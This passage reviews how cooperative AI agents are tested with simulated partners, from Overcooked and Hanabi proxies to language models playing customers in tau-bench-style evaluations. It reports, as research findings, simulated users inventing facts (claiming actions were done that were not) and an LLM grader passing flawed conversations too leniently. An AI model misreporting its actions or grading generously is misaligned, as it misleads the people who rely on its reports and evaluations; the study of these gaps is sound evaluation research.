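A researcher without human players must choose simulated partners that make a fair test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, object to the usual choices. Human proxies require recordings of human play and may not behave like people. Partners produced by the same method as the training partners are too similar to them. An average score also hides that some partners are easier to help than others.

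The ZSC-Eval toolkit creates partners by adding rewards for particular events, such as picking up a plate. The partners still receive the ordinary reward, so they don't sabotage the game. ZSC-Eval also trains a best response to each partner. It then picks partners whose best responses differ, because two partners may behave differently and still need the same kind of help.

The program compares best responses by counting how often each one causes various events and putting the counts into a vector θ. It measures the variety of a group of best responses by the determinant of the matrix of dot products θ_i · θ_j. For two vectors scaled to length 1, the determinant is 1 − (θ₁ · θ₂)². This is 0 if the two best responses cause events in the same proportions and 1 if they cause no events in common.

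ZSC-Eval compares the tested agent's score with the score of the best response to the same partner. Suppose an agent scores 100 with a clumsy partner and 150 with a skilled one, while the best responses score 110 and 300. By this measure, the agent did better with the clumsy partner, even though its raw score was lower.

Wang and colleagues report that ZSC-Eval's results were consistent with those of an experiment with people in Overcooked. But its test partners resemble the training partners in Hidden-Utility Self-Play, which also have private rewards for events. An agent trained by that method may therefore benefit from the kind of overlap between training and test partners that ZSC-Eval was designed to avoid.

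Other tests change the kitchen. OvercookedV2, from Gessler and colleagues, adds the need to communicate, which the original kitchens lacked. Most agents are trained and tested in the same few kitchens, so the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge places agents in new kitchens with new partners, where memorising a layout doesn't help.

### How well do proxies predict people?

Nobody has yet published a comparison of the Hanabi contest's scores with results from real players, and Dizdarević and colleagues leave that test for later work. The best available evidence is the earlier experiment by Hu, Wu and colleagues, in which the plain best response scored 23.19 with the clone it had trained with but only 16.73 with the 56 volunteers. The contest's best-response agents may also score higher with the proxies than they would with people, especially the agent trained on the full dataset, because its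 practice partner and the proxies learned from the same games.

Two of the other methods allow a looser comparison. In the study with 20 members of a board game club, the Other-Play agent would have averaged at most 13.75 under the usual scoring, and the self-play agent at most 3.75. With the proxies, the contest's versions of the two methods scored 13.91 and 10.16. Other-Play scored higher in both cases, but the gap was much smaller with the proxies. The agents weren't identical, so the proxies may not be the reason for the difference.

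The choice of community also matters. Two-player games averaged 15.88 points on BoardGameArena and 23.09 in the hanab.live collection. Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers collected the games, since none in the hanab.live collection scored zero. The collection method could also make the proxies more reliable than real hanab.live players.

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much hanab.live players rely on information beyond the literal content of hints. Suppose the hints and visible cards leave eight equally likely possibilities for a card, three of which would fit the stacks. Based on this information alone, playing the card would fail 62.5% of the time. If people who play such cards fail only 10% of the time, the gap is 52.5 percentage points, and they must have inferred something extra from their partners' choice of hints.

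Across 425 hanab.live games, the average gap was 26.2 points. Of the cards people played, 5.3% failed, compared with 15.6% if they had always picked the card that looked safest from the literal information. Fukushima and colleagues expect casual players to rely on conventions less. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) gives a likely reason: the hanab.live community publishes its conventions and teaches them to new players.

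Fukushima and colleagues also analysed games between people and three simple programs. People took similar risks with all three, choosing cards that would have failed about 40% of the time if judged only by the literal information they had. With the program whose hints took the most account of what the person would do, 14% of these cards failed, compared with 34% for a program that gave informative hints without considering this. People seem to have trusted that a hint was worth acting on even when their partner hadn't considered how they would act on it.

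The value of human data also depends on who the test partners are. According to Hu, Wu and colleagues, agents trained without human data scored about 16 with a clone of BoardGameArena players, while agents trained to work with that clone scored about 23. In the hanab.live contest, the best agent without human data came within 2 points of the one trained on the full dataset. Off-belief learning may suit expert conventions better than the habits of average players, though the weaker BoardGameArena clone also made more mistakes of its own.

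Dizdarević and colleagues point out that the H-Group system contains many techniques, which players combine in different ways. The proxies' play depends on the game so far, so an unexpected move can change it. But their networks are fixed and they carry nothing over from one game to the next, while people can learn between games. In the experiments by Hu, Wu and colleagues, experts who played a single game with the plain best response averaged 16.93, and a second group of experts who played with it repeatedly averaged 21.21. The second group knew they were playing with a program and earned money for each point, so learning may not explain the whole difference. A fixed proxy would miss any part of the difference that came from people getting used to their partner.

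## Do language models take people to be like themselves?

A language model learns to predict how a text continues, mostly from human writing. It therefore starts from something like behaviour cloning, and is closer to the Diplomacy agents that began with human games than to AlphaZero. Developers then train it further, often by reinforcement learning, to be a useful assistant. Because people are slow and expensive, developers often have a second language model play the user in this training and in tests. The second model stands in for a person, as the agent's copy does in self-play.

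Even without a simulated user, a model may have a mistaken idea of how people choose.

### Choosing between gambles

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked models to predict which of two gambles a person would pick. One option might be $5 for certain and the other an even chance of $7 or nothing. The average payout, or expected value, is $5 for the first and $3.50 for the second, so someone who cares only about the average takes the $5. But people also take long shots and turn down gambles with a higher average payout.

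The researchers used 9,831 such problems, with records of how many people had picked each option. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the option with the higher expected value, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices. Reasoning barely improved GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with people's choices, from 0.60 to 0.64, and raised its average squared error. A model that reasoned first tended to give the same answer every time, even though people often disagree about a gamble.

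The results were almost the same when the models had to choose as if they were participants themselves. This fits the self-play assumption but doesn't prove it, because the prompt asked the models to act as human participants.

In a second experiment, the models inferred preferences from choices. They compared 47 choices, such as picking one bundle of sweets over another, and judged which showed the strongest liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's judgements again closely matched a theory of rational choice. They also matched people's judgements, because people tend to assume that others choose rationally, even though they often don't themselves. A simulated person can therefore seem realistic to human judges but choose differently from real people.

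Liu and colleagues suggest that the training text is part of the cause, since writers and editors remove many mistakes from books and articles before publication. The study tested models from 2024, and there are newer results from strategic games.

### Two thirds of the average

In a game that economists call the beauty contest, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, their average is about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If they all work that out and pick 33, the best guess is about 22. Repeating this reasoning leads to 0, which is the equilibrium. Most people stop after a step or two, so the equilibrium guess usually loses. Suppose nine people's guesses average 30 and a tenth player picks 0. The overall average is then 27 and the target is 18, so a guess of 35 is closer than 0.

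Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, described this game to 28 models and told them their opponents were humans, other AI models, or AI models like themselves. Each model answered 50 times for each kind of opponent. Seven models, mostly older or smaller ones, didn't clearly distinguish between opponents. Among the other 21, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AI models. A guess of 20 is sensible, since people's guesses cluster around 22 to 33. These 21 models didn't treat people as copies of themselves, at least when the prompt mentioned people.

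Kim interprets this as self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that the models' training text probably includes typical human guesses, since researchers have published experiments with this game for three decades. No people took part in the test.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models with records of real players on MobLab, an online platform for economics experiments. In one test, the models saw the group's average from earlier rounds of a beauty contest and picked a number for the next. The best two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, won 17% of their sessions, which would be a poor result in groups of four but a good one in groups of ten. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model that reasons before it answers, won only 10%.

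Another test used only the first round, and the prompt told the model only that it was a player in an economics game. The guesses of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra were both 35.5 points away from people's on average, which would fit both models always picking 0 and people averaging about 35. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were about 19 points away.

The models did much better when Huang and colleagues asked them to describe how a whole population would play. Across several economic games, GPT-5.6 Sol's average error fell from 24.9 points to 6.5 on a 100-point scale, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 21.3 to 5.4. Current models seem to have a good deal of information about how people play, but they don't reliably use it when they choose a move.

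Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had seen something similar in GPT-4. In their game, two players want to choose the same activity but prefer different ones. People often solve this by taking turns. GPT-4 failed to take turns with a partner that alternated, although it could predict the partner's choices. It coordinated better when the researchers made it state its prediction before choosing.

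People can still beat language models at strategic games when there is no standard answer to recall. In *Colonel Blotto*, each player divides a fixed force among several battlefields and tries to outguess the opponent's division. *Not Yet* (2026) reports a Blotto tournament in which people did better than language models. The people seemed to treat the models' strategies much like those of other people, so they may have been making a version of the self-play assumption too.

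### Customers played by a language model

Simulated users are common in tests of customer-service assistants. In τ-bench, a widely used test, the assistant works for an online shop or an airline. A language model plays the customer and follows private instructions, such as to return a particular item. The assistant chats with the customer, looks up records and changes orders. It succeeds if the final database is correct and the customer has received the necessary information.

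In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as the assistant and varied only the model playing the customer. GPT-4o completed 67.0% of 115 retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with another copy of GPT-4o, and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o's best partner was therefore a different model, whereas in Hanabi a model tends to do best with its own copy.

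The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each person played the customer in four of 18 tasks. The researchers had chosen these tasks using trial runs in which GPT-4o played both roles, five times per task. They included three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five, so GPT-4o's average success rate was 50%.

The assistant succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants, close to the average for simulated customers, but the results for individual tasks differed more. People succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at tasks that simulated customers had always failed, and in only 39.0% of attempts at tasks where simulated customers had succeeded three times out of five.

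Part of this gap would appear even with a perfect simulator. A task with a true success rate of 30% has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row. The tasks selected for having the worst results therefore include some that did badly by chance, and new runs of the selected tasks with simulated customers would probably have gone better too.

The differences between groups of people don't have this problem. The assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. This gap remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was nearly 19 percentage points, though one of the two dialect groups had only 22 people. Differences between countries were small and not significant. Testing with only one simulated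 customer can't show that an assistant serves some people worse than others.

Simulated customers also used polite phrases in 39% of their turns, compared with 20% for people, and asked questions roughly twice as often. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the assistant alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers, but only about a quarter of those with people. People more often caused the failure themselves, for example by misunderstanding their instructions or following only some of them. A developer who looked only at simulated conversations might therefore put too little work into helping confused customers. But customers outside the study have no instructions to misunderstand, so the study may exaggerate how often customers cause failures.

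### An easier customer

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the assistant. GPT-5.2 succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

This may be because simulated customers behave differently from people in the conversations. A person might begin by asking for help with a return and give only a first name, while a simulated customer tends to give a full name, email address, order number and order date all at once. Very short messages made up 29% of people's turns but 1% of GPT-4o's. When something went wrong, people sometimes got angry, while simulated customers more often politely tried another approach.

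The simulated customers also rated the assistant too generously. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the assistant seemed were higher than people's by more than half the length of the scale. The gap between 63.6% and 77.8% is in τ-bench's automatic score, which is a poor guide to how satisfied people were, since they considered 71% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful.

### Leaks and invented facts

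*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested whether simulated users follow their instructions, rather than whether they resemble people. It used 375 tasks from telecom, airline, retail and banking services. GPT-5.5 was always the assistant, and seven different models played the user.

| Simulated user | Tasks the assistant completed | Conversations in which the user followed all its instructions |
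|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9% | 61.2% |
| Gemma-31B | 73.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemma-26B | 72.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.4% | 59.9% |

The choice of user changed the assistant's score by up to 15.2 points. Even among successful conversations, the user broke at least one of its instructions in 24.4%.

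The most common fault was giving information before the assistant had asked for it. One simulated telecom customer opened with a name and phone number, despite instructions to wait. Other simulated customers invented facts. One said it was turning off its phone's flight mode but never did, and another said a picture message had gone through without any evidence that it had.

Another language model graded the conversations, and it was probably too lenient. A separate check found 54 telecom conversations in which the user had skipped a required action, and the grader had passed 23 of them on every point.

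When simulated customers gave information too early, the assistant's success rate fell by only 4 points on average, so the score hardly reveals the problem. But in successful conversations, the assistant also asked fewer questions and took about one fewer action, such as a database lookup. This could matter a great deal in training. Suppose an assistant fails whenever it lacks an order number, and simulated customers volunteer the number 95% of the time. Learning to ask for it can then raise the success rate by at most 5 points. If real customers volunteer it only 40% of the time, learning to ask can raise the success rate with them by up to 60 points.

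### When a simulated user is good enough

Simulated users can still be useful for comparing assistants. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project, SimulatorArena, in which simulated users with detailed profiles ranked assistants much as people did. SimulatorArena covered only maths tutoring and document writing. A ranking can be right even if every score is too high, as long as the simulated user makes the task easier by about the same amount for every assistant. The ranking is more likely to be wrong if one assistant is much better than another at drawing information out of people.

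Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, found that a model was roughly right about when people rely more on an AI's answer but badly wrong about how often they do. In the original experiment, people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. They relied on it 83–90% of the time when the wording was confident and 6–15% when it was hesitant. Qwen2.5-72B's ordering of the experiment's 15 combinations of subject and wording had a correlation of 0.87 with people's, but its rates were off by 31 percentage points on average. The best model's were off by 22.5. These were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the best current models may do better.

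One possible remedy is to train models to imitate users. Jain and Sandhu note that such models sound more human than assistants that are only told to play a user, but they did poorly in τ-bench. Zhou and colleagues combined their measures of behaviour, results and ratings into a score out of 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with other people, the best general-purpose model scored 76.0, and four models trained to imitate users or other human behaviour scored between 46.9 and 67.2. One of these four sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

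The assistant also succeeded less often with these four models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to more realistic behaviour. Most of the four were small, so we can't infer much from the comparison about what a large model could do with the same training. The cloned Hanabi player had a similar weakness, since it predicted people's moves well but couldn't complete a game.

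Training on records of human behaviour helped more in the tests by Huang and colleagues. They trained two models on about 650,000 examples from economic games, personality surveys and research papers. This improved the models' predictions for a population by 46–63% and for individuals by 4–12%. General-purpose models also gave answers that were too alike. The leading ones showed only 53–70% of the spread in people's answers. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, showed 93% but was among the worst at predicting what a particular person would do.

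Improving a model's instructions takes fewer resources than retraining it, but the results are mixed. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling simulated customers to be less polite brought the assistant's results closer to its results with some groups of people. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on the differences they had found. Some of the model's habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 in a small trial.

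It is also hard to tell when a simulated user is realistic. Hathidara and colleagues compared simulated messages with those of real users in 795 conversations, using language models as judges as well as vocabulary statistics. Some simulated users scored well with the judges but had a range of vocabulary unlike people's, and the scores changed with the choice of judge.

### What human text supplies

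Human text gives language models many conventions that self-play can't discover. Cicero could negotiate with Diplomacy players in English because it had learned from such text. A simulated customer and an assistant have both learned what an order number is and that the customer normally explains the problem first, so they are unlikely to start out with secret codes like those self-play agents develop in Hanabi. Long training together could still pull them away from human usage, as self-play did with Diplomacy agents first trained to imitate people.

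Text helps less when it contains several conventions, or none that fits the situation. Models disagreed about what the light meant in the cat-and-dog game, and DeepSeek-R1 did better at two-player Hanabi when its prompt described its partners' conventions.

The Overcooked results apply more directly to simulated users than the Hanabi results do. The self-play agents in Overcooked had never trained with a slow or hesitant partner, and an assistant trained only with simulated customers will similarly have encountered few who are impatient or vague. Using several models as customers may not solve this, because they may all be more forthcoming than people, just as self-play agents from separate training runs can share a habit that people lack.

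How much this harms an assistant's training is less certain. Developers have begun to use simulated users in reinforcement learning, but Jain and Sandhu, Zhou and colleagues, and Seshadri and colleagues all tested finished assistants. An assistant starts with far more knowledge of people than a self-play cook does, and might keep asking good questions even if training rarely rewards it. Jain and Sandhu propose comparing assistants trained with simulated users that follow their instructions well to assistants trained with ones that don't. Testing both kinds of assistant with real customers would also show whether the difference matters to people.
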